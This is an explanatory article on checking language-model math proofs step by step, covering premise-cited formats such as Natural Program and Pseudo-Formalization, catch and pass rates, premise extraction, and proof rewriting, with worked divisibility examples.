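# Checking language-model math proofs step by step, with premises cited

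## What it means to check a proof's steps

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from given facts and reaches a conclusion through steps, each of which follows from what came before. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs of everything from school exercises to famous open problems, and some of those proofs contain mistakes that are hard to spot. One way to look for the mistakes is to have the model number its steps and list the statements each step rests on, so that a checker can go through them one at a time. The checker may be another model, the same model, or a person.

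### Answers, informal proofs and formal proofs

A final answer is the easiest thing to check, because it is a number or short expression that a program can compare with the known solution. Models have become very good at producing correct ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, two American school contests that MathArena grades by final answer.

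A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Jerry has a six-sided die, and the task is to subtract his chance of rolling two even numbers in a row from his chance of getting more than 3 on one roll. Three of the six faces are greater than 3, so the chance of getting more than 3 is 50%. The chance of two even rolls in a row is 50% × 50% = 25%, so the difference is 25%.

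GPT-3.5 also answered 25%, but it made two counting mistakes. It counted two faces above 3 instead of three, which gave 1/3, and three ways of rolling two even numbers among the 36 possible pairs instead of nine, which gave 1/12. It then subtracted 1/12 from 1/3 to get 1/4. Both probabilities were too low by exactly one sixth, so the mistakes cancelled, and a program that compared only final answers would have marked the answer correct.

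Solutions with right final answers more often contain faulty steps when the problems are harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open-source models. Among the solutions with right final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Stronger models also had this problem, but to different degrees. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a correct proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on answers alone, lost only 8% of its accuracy when the graders required a proof.

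An informal proof is written in the mixture of prose and formulas used in textbooks and journals. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that such proofs leave out routine algebra and elementary logic to stay readable. The checker therefore has to decide whether each omission is harmless or leaves a gap in the argument, and no program can settle that mechanically. Human judges also make mistakes. When two of the judges recruited by Dekoninck and colleagues graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, and most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. Long proofs are even harder to check. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way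 to pack spheres, and could not certify it as a whole.

A formal proof is computer code. Its author writes the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that the argument follows from basic axioms without gaps. By late 2026 models were proving major results, some with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude, which runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Many informal proofs still need a reader. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released its model's output on two other long-standing problems in October so that experts could begin working out what it meant.

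A Lean version of a proof does not settle whether the informal proof is right. Lean verifies only the formal statement submitted to it, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithSieve* about using Lean to grade informal proofs. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and wrote a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it used the right factorisation, so the code compiled even though the informal proof was wrong.

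Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in serious work too. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, contains an estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, and the closest theorem in the accompanying Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't guarantee the paper's argument, so somebody has to check the paper in the usual way, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

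### When a step is valid

A step is one numbered assertion in a proof, together with its justification. Its premises are the given facts and earlier steps on which it rests. Ling and colleagues call a step valid if it follows logically from its premises, and they write V(sᵢ) = 1 for a valid step sᵢ and V(sᵢ) = 0 for an invalid one. A proof S with m steps is valid if all its steps are:

V(S) = V(s₁) ∧ V(s₂) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ)

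The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single invalid step makes the whole proof invalid, however good the rest is.

A step is valid in this sense if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. The last line of GPT-3.5's dice solution is an example. If the two probabilities were 1/3 and 1/12, their difference would be 1/4, so the subtraction is valid even though it rests on false premises. The result happens to be true here, but a valid step with false premises can also lead to a false statement. A valid step that rests on a false earlier step has an inherited error, and a proof can have many of these in a row. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one wrong intermediate claim can leave the remainder "locally valid but globally unsound".

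If the given facts are true, checking that every step is valid is enough to rule out false lines. A valid step 1 is true because it rests only on given facts. A valid step 2 is then true because it rests on given facts and perhaps step 1, and so on to the last line. So if any line is false, that line or an earlier one must be an invalid step. A checker that never misses an invalid step will therefore reject any proof with a false line, without having to judge separately whether each line is true.

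How the checker labels the steps after the first invalid one does not affect the verdict on the whole proof. It matters a good deal for counting correct steps, though, and researchers have not settled on one rule. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had human experts mark a step as wrong if it derived from an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error, because they thought the status of later steps was debatable. Ling and colleagues' definition counts a step as valid if its only error is inherited.

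Pandit and colleagues also require more of a step than a true conclusion. The step must correctly state and apply any result it invokes, and "X follows from Y" gets no credit if Y is unjustified. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right on recent competition problems, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

### Four things "step by step" can mean

People use the phrase "checking step by step" for at least four arrangements:

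- The proof comes in steps. The author may write it that way, or somebody may divide it up afterwards. Zheng and colleagues had a model redo the paragraph breaks in their solutions, because some solutions chopped the reasoning into fragments and others ran several steps together. In the Natural Program format of Ling and colleagues, each step also cites its premises by number.
- The checker goes through the steps within one query, meaning one request to the model. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has the checker quote a few sentences, reason about them, repeat this through the proof, and then give a single verdict. This is still whole-proof grading, since the checker has the entire proof in front of it and returns one judgement.
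- Each step gets its own query. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had a model split a proof into steps and then prompted it again for each step, with that step highlighted. This is separate step checking. The pieces can be larger than a step: in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) the verifier examines one component of a proof in depth and audits the results that the component cites.
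- Each query shows only that step's premises. In the method of Ling and colleagues the checker gets the step, the statements it cites and an instruction to end with yes or no. The rest of the proof is out of sight. They conjecture that irrelevant statements are what lead a model astray when it reads a whole solution at once.

These mostly combine freely. A checker can work through a proof with numbered steps in one query, or get a separate query for each step and still see everything. (Hiding all but the premises does require separate queries.)

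Published comparisons often change several parts of the checking procedure at once. In the main experiment of Ling and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged either an ordinary solution as a whole or a solution in the Natural Program format, with one query per step and only the cited premises visible. Average accuracy was 52% for whole solutions and 69% for step checks. That is a large gain, but the format, the number of queries, the amount of visible text and the number of worked examples in the prompt (two for whole solutions, one for step checks) all changed. A further experiment kept the format and the separate queries and varied only which premises the checker saw. Accuracy was higher with only the cited premises on five of the six datasets. This is much better evidence about the effect of hiding text, but it doesn't show whether the separate queries helped.

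Mahdavi and colleagues compared grading whole proofs with querying each step separately, and preferred whole-proof grading. Their step queries did not limit the text to cited premises, and the proofs did not cite premises by number. This result therefore does not contradict the one from 2023, because the two teams tested different methods.

### Catch rate, pass rate and balanced F1

A checker can accept a flawed proof or reject a sound one, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. The counts below, from Wang and colleagues, are for a baseline in which a model judged 350 olympiad-style proofs directly, without Lean.

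| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs | 189 | 8 | 197 |
| Sound proofs | 33 | 120 | 153 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed proofs that the checker rejects, here 189 of 197, or 96%. The pass rate is the share of sound proofs that it accepts, here 120 of 153, or 78%. This checker misses few flawed proofs but rejects more than a fifth of the sound ones. Both rates can be defined the same way for individual steps.

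Balanced F1 puts the two rates into one number, their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × catch rate × pass rate / (catch rate + pass rate)

Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is 86% here. Unlike an ordinary average, it is low if either rate is low. When GPT-3.5 judged whole GSM8K solutions for Ling and colleagues, it accepted 98% of the sound ones and rejected 2% of the flawed ones. The average of those rates is 50%, which might suggest a mediocre checker, but balanced F1 is 4%, which better describes a checker that accepts nearly everything.

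The name comes from Pandit and colleagues, while Zheng and colleagues call the same formula F1. In tests that ask for the first bad step, a flawed proof counts as caught only if the checker names the right step, so scores are lower than they would be if the checker only had to detect that the proof was flawed.

Many papers instead report recall, the share of all "positive" cases that the checker identifies, and precision, the share of its "positive" verdicts that are right. But papers differ on what "positive" means. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, a positive is a mistake, so recall is a catch rate for individual mistakes. For Mahdavi and colleagues, a positive is a sound proof, so recall is the pass rate. For the checker and proofs in the table above, counting flawed proofs as positive gives a recall of 96% and a precision of 85%, while counting sound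 proofs as positive gives a recall of 78% and a precision of 94%.

Another drawback of precision is that it depends on how many of the proofs were flawed. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 model-written proofs of two very hard olympiad problems, all of them flawed. It rejected 41, a catch rate of 85%, but its precision in accepting proofs was zero because the seven it accepted were also wrong. Anyone setting up a check needs to know the catch rate, the pass rate, and roughly how often the incoming proofs are sound.

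A paper's reported figures are sometimes enough to calculate the catch rate and the pass rate. For whole-proof grading by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, Mahdavi and colleagues report a precision of 73.6%, a recall of 78.5% and an accuracy of 89.1%. The recall is the pass rate. Together, the three figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were sound. Out of 1,000 proofs, about 219 would be sound, and the checker would accept 172 of them. At 73.6% precision, it would accept about 234 proofs in all, including 62 flawed ones. It would therefore reject 719 of the 781 flawed proofs, a catch rate of about 92%. The following sections give both rates wherever the published figures allow.

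## Writing a proof as numbered steps that cite their premises

The short proof below reaches a false conclusion, that if n is a whole number and 12 divides n², then 12 divides n:

> Suppose that 12 divides n². Then 4 and 3 both divide n². It follows that 3 divides n, and likewise that 4 divides n. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n.

The claim fails for n = 6, because 12 divides 36 but does not divide 6. A hurried reader might still accept the proof, since most of it is right. If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, because 3 is prime. The proof then uses the word "likewise" to apply the same reasoning to 4, which is not prime and can divide n² without dividing n.

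In the premise-cited format, every step lists the numbers of the statements it rests on:

- #1. 12 divides n². (given)
- #2. To prove: 12 divides n.
- #3. (by #1) 4 and 3 divide n².
- #4. (by #3) 3 divides n.
- #5. (by #3) 4 divides n.
- #6. (by #4, #5) 12 divides n.

The mistake is now confined to step #5. A checker only has to decide whether "4 and 3 divide n²" is enough to show that 4 divides n, and n = 6 shows that it is not. Step #6 is valid, because every multiple of both 3 and 4 is a multiple of 12, but it has an inherited error because it depends on #5. Step #4 does not depend on #5, so it is unaffected. Replacing #5 with "2 divides n", which does follow from #3, would give a sound proof that 6 divides n.

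### The Natural Program format

Ling and colleagues designed Natural Program for problems that have a final answer, but it can be used for proofs with little change. The first of its two instructions, "First, let's write down all the statements and relationships in the question with labels", produces a numbered list of the given facts and the question itself. The second has the model answer "step by step with reference to the question and reasoning process". Each step starts with its own number and the numbers of the premises it uses, as in "#6. (by #1 #5)". The numbering continues from the given facts, so each number refers to only one statement.

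A step should cite the smallest set of statements it needs. The last step also has to carry the tag "Final Step", cite the number of the original question and state the answer. The proof above would therefore need a seventh line, "(by #2 #6)", to confirm that #6 matches the claim in #2. Writing this line makes the author compare the last result with the claim, so a proof that ended with "6 divides n" would fail at this step.

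The model learns the format from one worked example in the prompt. In the example for word problems, Alice buys five apples at half of $2 each and sells two of them for $1. Statements #1 to #3 record these facts, and #4 is the question of how much less money she has at the end. Step #5 (by #2) calculates the price per apple, #6 (by #1 #5) the cost of all five, #7 (by #3) the money she gets back and #8 (by #6 #7) the difference, which is $4. Step #9 (by #4 #8) gives this as the answer. Ling and colleagues wrote different examples for multiple-choice problems, dates and a letter puzzle. None of the examples is a proof, so a prompt for proofs in this format should include a new example that is a proof.

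### Modules and inherited assumptions

A flat list becomes awkward when a proof runs to hundreds of lines and has definitions or assumptions that apply only to some of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a richer format for such proofs. Its unit is a module (P, c, π), which consists of premises P, a conclusion c and a proof π of that conclusion, all in ordinary mathematical language. The argument about 12 could become three modules:

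| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | n is a whole number; 12 divides n² | 12 divides n | By Propositions 1 and 2, both 3 and 4 divide n. They have no common factor, so 12 divides n. |
| Proposition 1 | As in the theorem | 3 divides n | 3 divides n² and is prime, so it divides n. |
| Proposition 2 | As in the theorem | 4 divides n | 4 divides n², so it divides n. |

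Two graphs record how the modules are related. In the dependency graph, an arrow runs from one module to another if the proof of the first uses the conclusion of the second. Here the arrows run from the theorem to each proposition. The graph must be acyclic (no chain of arrows leads back to its start), or the argument would be circular.

The other graph records which assumptions carry over. Both propositions inherit "12 divides n²" from the theorem, so in this graph the arrows run from the propositions to the theorem. A module may use its own premises and those of all its ancestors, the modules it inherits from directly or indirectly. For module i the available premises are therefore

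Pᵢ ∪ (the union of Pⱼ over all ancestors j of module i)

Each module inherits directly from at most one other, so this graph is a tree or several separate trees. This limit prevents a module from receiving "n is odd" from one parent and "n is even" from another. The nesting resembles the structured proofs that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed for human readers.

Nothing in this definition stops an author from putting an entire difficult proof into one module. *Pseudo-Formalization* therefore calls a proof "good" if the inheritance tree has depth at most D and the premises, conclusion and proof of each module have length at most L, where D and L do not grow with the number of modules. It then proves a theorem about such proofs. A transformer of fixed size (the type of neural network behind language models) can check a good proof with m modules in about m calls, and each call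 needs a context of at most

c × L × (L + D + 1)

where c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure. The context is the text that the model has to handle in one call. Its length does not depend on m, whereas a single call that takes in the whole proof needs a context that grows in proportion to m.

The bound comes mostly from counting what the checker must read. To check a module, it needs the module's own text, the premises of its ancestors, and the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses. A module has at most D ancestors. It uses at most L modules, because its proof has at most L characters and naming each module takes at least one. Every piece has length at most L, which gives the formula up to a constant. The theorem also assumes that the checking procedure runs in time proportional to the length of its input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed earlier that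 a transformer can simulate such a procedure by writing out its intermediate work, and the limit on running time keeps that work short too.

Typical modules need much less than the bound. If each part of a module has at most 1,000 characters, a module with two ancestors that uses three others needs up to 3,000 characters for its own text, 2,000 for the ancestors' premises, and 6,000 for the premises and conclusions of the three other modules. The total is at most 11,000 characters, however long the whole proof is. The formula gives about a million times the constant, because under its assumptions a module of this size could use up to 1,000 others.

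The theorem is about length and not about accuracy. The transformer reproduces the verdicts of whatever checking procedure it simulates, including a bad one. The expected gain in accuracy comes from a separate observation, known as context rot, that models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. The theorem also takes for granted that somebody has already produced a good proof in this format. That can be hard to do. If a theorem splits into 500 cases, its last step uses all 500, unless the author adds intermediate results that collect them in groups. On olympiad-level proofs the condition did seem to hold in practice: the average text per module check did not grow with the length of the proof. (The prompt allowed only three levels, called theorem, proposition and lemma, so the depth could not grow either.)

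### Choices to make before writing

Steps can be too large or too small. If an author merged #4 and #5 into "3 and 4 divide n", a checker could still reject the step, but the verdict would no longer show which half was wrong. Very small steps add work, because each one needs its own list of premises and perhaps its own query.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues describe two choices in checking a proof: how large a unit to check, and how much of the earlier text to show with it. For tightly structured arguments, they recommend checking single statements, shown with only their direct premises. They consider it unreliable to extract premises from loose prose, so there they prefer checking whole paragraphs, shown with everything the checker has already accepted. These larger units must be complete pieces of reasoning, such as a lemma or a paragraph, so that no argument is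 cut in the middle.

Pseudo-Formalization takes an approach between these. Its rewriting prompt keeps low-level reasoning together inside lemmas and rules out breaking a theorem down into a single proposition that restates it. The rewritten Hard2Verify solutions averaged 9.9 modules, close to the average of 9.3 steps in the benchmark's own division.

Temporary assumptions need more care. Take a proof by contradiction that n is even if 4 divides n²:

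- #1. 4 divides n². (given)
- #2. To prove: n is even.
- #3. Assume that n is odd.
- #4. (by #3) n² is odd.
- #5. (by #1, #3, #4) This is a contradiction, so n is even.

The proof is sound, but #4 is false. It holds only under the assumption in #3, and the flat list does not mark where that assumption ends. If the proof continued with "#6. (by #4) n² + 1 is even", the new step would follow validly from #4 but would also be false. Valid steps are guaranteed to lead only to true lines when the starting facts are true, and #3 is not.

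Natural Program has no notation for this. In Pseudo-Formalization, "n² is odd" would belong to a module whose premises include "n is odd", and any proof that used the module's conclusion would first have to establish those premises. An author who wants to keep a flat list can include the condition in the step, as in "If n is odd, then n² is odd".

Each theorem from outside the proof should have its own line that states its conditions. Step #4 in the proof about 12 relies on Euclid's lemma: if a prime p divides ab, then p divides a or b. The step follows by taking p = 3 and a = b = n. Citing the same line to justify #5 would require p = 4, which is not prime, so the mistake would be hard to overlook. If the author wrote only "by Euclid's lemma", the checker would have to remember that p must be prime.

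A proof can't list every fact it uses, though. Ling and colleagues let a step use common knowledge without citing it. For example, if a problem is about someone who eats four apples a day in November, the solution may use the fact that November has 30 days. A checker should still reject a step that uses 29 days. Step #6 in the proof about 12 similarly needs the fact that 3 and 4 have no common factor greater than 1, and few people would want a separate line for that.

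False statements can also sound like common knowledge. "A number that divides n² divides n" is true of every prime but not of every number, and it is the error in #5. A workable rule is to leave out arithmetic and definitions but state any general fact that has conditions.

### Asking the prover for the format

The most direct way to get a proof in this format is to have the model write it that way. The model then supplies the citations itself, so nobody has to guess which premises a step was meant to use. Ling and colleagues tested whether the extra structure makes GPT-3.5 worse at solving problems, sampling ten solutions per problem and taking the most common final answer. The table compares ordinary step-by-step solutions with solutions in the Natural Program format, before any checking.

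| Problems | Ordinary format | Natural Program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Date (calendar questions) | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Last Letters (joining the last letters of words) | 81.6% | 93.0% |

On the four sets of maths problems, the format changed accuracy very little, from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. The one large gain came on a letter puzzle. When Ling and colleagues also threw out solutions that failed the step checks before taking the vote, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.0 points compared with the format alone. They attribute the drop partly to solutions that had the right answer but faulty reasoning.

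These results are reassuring, but they cover only short problems and an old model, so they don't show whether a current model writes worse olympiad or research proofs when it has to number every step and cite its premises. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* expects this extra work to be small compared with finding a correct proof, but doesn't measure it. The paper also suggests training models to write in its format directly.

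Models also cite the wrong statements. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March (#1) and 0.35 inches less fell in April (#2). GPT-3.5 correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only #2. A checker given only the cited premises cannot trace the 0.81, and Ling and colleagues' check rejected the step. They count this as a reasoning error, but for a reader who only wants to know whether the solution is sound, the check wrongly rejected a correct step because of a citation mistake.

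A simple program can catch some slips of this kind before any model reads the proof, by looking for a cited number that does not exist or a step that cites itself or a later step. It would not have caught the rain example, since #2 exists and comes earlier. An easy remedy there is to send the step back to the prover and ask whether its list of premises is complete.

The given facts need checking too if the prover writes them. If the prover had listed "12 divides n" as a given fact in the proof about 12, a single valid step would have reached the conclusion, and the proof would have been worthless. It is safest for the person posing the problem to write the given facts and the claim, and to have the model start at the first step.

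### Adding premise links to a finished proof

Many proofs are written by a model or a person who never saw this format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, keep the steps as they are and have a model add the citations to premises. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). Step 0 contains the problem statement and general mathematical principles, so later steps can cite these too.

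They define the premises of a step sᵢ as a set Pᵢ of earlier steps with two properties. Let F(s | P) be 1 if the statements in P are enough to verify step s, and 0 otherwise.

- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the premises alone are enough.
- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so none of them is superfluous.

For step #6 in the proof about 12, the set {#4, #5} has both properties. Neither premise is enough alone, because n = 3 is a counterexample if the checker is given only #4 (3 divides n), and n = 4 is a counterexample if it is given only #5 (4 divides n).

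More than one set of premises can satisfy the definition. Suppose the proof went on to say that n is even. This follows from #3, since 4 divides n² and odd numbers have odd squares, and also from #5, since 4 divides n. Both {#3} and {#5} satisfy the definition, but the step inherits an error only if it rests on #5. The prompt that Mukherjee and colleagues gave their models is more helpful here because it told them to count an earlier step as a premise if the new step relies on it directly, which points to the argument the author actually made.

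Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways of finding each step's premises. In the first, the model receives the problem, the solution so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it classifies each earlier step separately as a premise of the new step or not. The second method takes one query per pair of steps, so the number of queries grows with the square of the number of steps. A 50-step proof needs 1,225 queries with this method, compared with 50 with the first.

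The test set had 607 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. GPT-4o had inserted deliberate errors into about a third of them. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 annotations and disagreed with four, usually because o1-preview had listed too many premises. The table shows precision and recall for asking about all premises at once, counting a step's real premises as positives.

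| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% | 51% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 95% | 73% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 86% | 58% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 69% | 90% |

The larger models found about 90% or more of the premises, but on MATH about 30% of the premises they listed were unnecessary. All six models did worse on MATH than on the easier GSM8K problems.

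Identifying premises one pair of steps at a time took more computation and mostly gave worse results when Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o, on solutions that had the right answer, recall rose from 94% to 99% but precision fell from 89% to 75%. On solutions with inserted errors, GPT-4o's recall fell from 95% to 79% and its precision from 83% to 67%, while GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 87% to 54%. The models often listed indirect premises. For example, step #6 depends indirectly on #3 because #4 and #5 follow from it, but checking #6 requires only #4 and #5.

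A missing premise generally does more harm than an unnecessary one. Suppose the model lists #4 as a premise of #6 but omits #5. A checker given only "3 divides n" should reject #6, even though the step is valid. The link to the false step is also lost, so nothing shows that #6 inherits an error. If the model instead lists #1 along with #4 and #5, the checker gets one extra true statement and can still confirm the step. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues regard recall as the most important measure.

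Superfluous premises can still cause problems. GPT-3.5 judged steps better when given only the cited premises, so extra text can make a checker less accurate. Citing a false step unnecessarily also makes a sound step appear to inherit an error. If a later step derived "9 divides n²" from #4, but the model also listed #5 as a premise, that step would wrongly count as tainted. The proof would still be judged invalid because #5 is invalid, but the count of correct steps would be too low.

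The solutions in this test had about 11 premise links on average, so a model with 90% recall would miss roughly one per solution. If recall stayed the same, it would miss about ten in a proof with 100 links, and each missed link could lead to the rejection of a valid step. Missed links did little harm in these tests. For the three models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, step checks with the model's own premise lists scored at most 3.5 percentage points below checks with the reference lists, and in some cases above them. However, those were short solutions to school problems, and Fang and colleagues expect premise extraction to break down on long proofs in loose prose.

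### Rewriting the proof and comparing it with the original

A model can also rewrite the whole proof once it is finished. This suits prose that doesn't divide neatly into steps, but the rewrite may no longer be the same proof. In the false proof about 12, for example, a model might change "4 divides n" to "2 divides n" and the conclusion to "6 divides n". A checker would then rightly accept the rewrite, even though the original is wrong. Similarly, ChatGPT corrected the wrong factorisation of a polynomial while putting the argument into Lean. A rewrite can also drop a justification and make a sound proof look incomplete.

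The rewriting prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* is meant to prevent both. It instructs the model to keep the original order, notation and wording wherever possible, and forbids it to repair the proof, add justifications or claim more than the original. Every component must state its assumptions and may rely only on earlier components at the same level. The model puts each statement and each proof between labelled tags so that a program can parse the rewrite.

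For competition problems, the model then compares each theorem, proposition and lemma with the original in a separate query. It checks for stronger or weaker claims, added or missing arguments and assumptions, and changes in what a symbol means. The model is instructed not to judge whether the original proof is right. If the comparison finds a difference, the model gets its rewrite back with a list of the differences and tries again, up to three attempts in total. After the third attempt, the pipeline uses the rewrite even if differences remain, as long as the program can read it.

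The benefit of the comparison is less clear. When the researchers left it out, the whole pipeline cost about a quarter less and became only slightly worse at finding faulty steps. They let users decide whether the improvement is worth the money. The comparison may matter so little partly because the pipeline has another safeguard. After checking the modules, it uses a further query to check any objections against the original solution and discard those that apply only to the rewrite.

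Rewriting a proof as numbered steps can put an earlier result next to a later step that uses it. In one solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, an early result was that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That does not follow, since {1, −2} has elements of both signs but does not contain any number together with its negative. In the rewritten proof, the checker saw the exact statement of the earlier result when it checked the lemma, and it spotted the difference.

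For research-level proofs, the researchers cut costs by rewriting each proof once and reusing the rewrite for several rounds of checking. Any mistake in the rewrite therefore carries into every round.

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) try to pick the best of up to 200 answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to the same question. For every check, the model makes a new rewrite of the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looks for errors in it within the same conversation. The researchers argue that a free-flowing chain of thought helps a model find an answer, but a rigorous, modular text is easier to check. On that view, the prover should write in whatever form helps it find the answer, and the formatting should come later.

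To see what the rewriting contributed, they ran the check with different prompts on 1,080 answers to the hardest problems in MATH and 120 answers to six questions from AIME 2023. The model checked each answer 20 times, and they counted an answer as rejected if enough of those checks found an error. The catch rates and pass rates below are calculated from the paper's error rates, which are based on whether each answer was right, not whether its proof was sound.

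| Prompt | MATH catch rate | MATH pass rate | AIME catch rate | AIME pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with rewriting | 83% | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| Shorter prompt | 83% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
| Full prompt, without rewriting | 82% | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Pieces checked in separate conversations | 77% | 81% | 86% | 89% |

Rewriting helped on both sets, but on MATH it raised the catch rate by only one point and the pass rate by two. The shorter prompt, which left out details such as an instruction not to cut the text short, lowered the pass rate by three points on the same problems. Rewriting therefore made no more difference on MATH than ordinary changes in prompt wording. On AIME, the catch rate rose by five points and the pass rate by four, but these gains come from only six questions. Zhao and colleagues also note that they tried few prompts and did not tune them.

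The rewriting makes every check longer. On AIME, a single check produced about 13,000 tokens of output (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), which cost around 6.5 cents at the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Checking 200 answers 50 times each cost about $650 per question. Running a preliminary round of ten checks to discard the weakest answers reduced this to about $200.

Splitting the check into separate conversations, each judging one piece of the answer, produced the biggest drop in the table. On MATH, the catch rate fell by six points and the pass rate by five compared with the full prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated checks that raised too many objections to correct answers.

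## Checking one step against its premises

Once a proof cites its premises by number, a short program can look them up and write the query for each step. The query for step #5 of the proof about 12 contains the premise "4 and 3 divide n²", the step "4 divides n", and a question about whether the step follows. The checker should answer no. The query for step #6 contains the premises "3 divides n" and "4 divides n" and the step "12 divides n", and the checker should answer yes.

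The checker has to take the premises of #6 as true, or it would report the mistake in #5 a second time. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore instruct the model to assume the premises are correct and judge only the step.

Every query should include the cited premises and state what its symbols stand for, whether or not the step cites that information. For example, step #4, "3 divides n", cites only #3, "4 and 3 divide n²". The step also needs n to be a whole number, because it fails for n = √12, whose square is 12. The original claim includes this condition, but the list has no separate line for it, so looking up the cited steps would miss it. In Pseudo-Formalization, the modules inherit such facts from the theorem above them.

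### Writing the question and reading the answer

Ling and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a worked example that breaks the yes-or-no check into three parts. The model looks for the source of every number in the step (the grounding check), judges the logic (the reasoning check), and redoes the arithmetic (the calculation check). If any part fails, the answer is no.

This suits word problems better than proofs. In step #5, the number 4 comes from the premise and there is nothing to calculate, so only the reasoning check can catch the mistake. A prompt for proofs should say more about the reasoning check. For research-level proofs, the prompts in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tell the checker to confirm that the proof uses each cited result correctly and to look for counterexamples. The search for a counterexample to #5 would be short, since 6 is the smallest positive whole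 number whose square is divisible by both 3 and 4.

The grounding check in the worked example accepts 5 as the given number of apples, but the premise is that Alice gets 2, so the example deserves a careful reading before anyone reuses it.

The checking program also needs a rule for unclear answers. Ling and colleagues' program looked for a yes or a no in the last sentence of the response. If it found something like "not applicable" instead, it counted the step as valid. Counting unclear answers as valid can only lower the share of errors caught, so a check meant to find errors should ask again or count the step as unverified.

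The checker in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* must describe any fault it finds and put it in one of three classes: a gap that needs a substantial new argument, an omission that an expert would accept, or a wrong justification that a small repair would fix. Step #5 falls in the first class because its claim is false, so no argument can prove it. An objection that #6 never mentions that 3 and 4 have no common factor would fall in the second. The classes separate false steps from those that leave out routine work, which a yes or no would not do, so a later stage can decide which objections matter.

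The same prompt separates statements the checker may rely on from statements included only to explain definitions and assumptions. The theorem itself is in the second group. Without this distinction, if a query for #5 included line #2, "To prove: 12 divides n", the checker could use the theorem to justify a step in the theorem's own proof, because 4 divides n whenever 12 does.

### Only the cited premises, or everything so far

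The main choice is how much of the earlier proof to show the checker. Extra statements can mislead it. If the query for #5 includes #4, the true claim that 3 divides n appears next to a very similar claim about 4, and the model may make the same unjustified inference as the author. But a checker given the whole proof so far can find a premise that the author forgot to cite, as in the rain problem.

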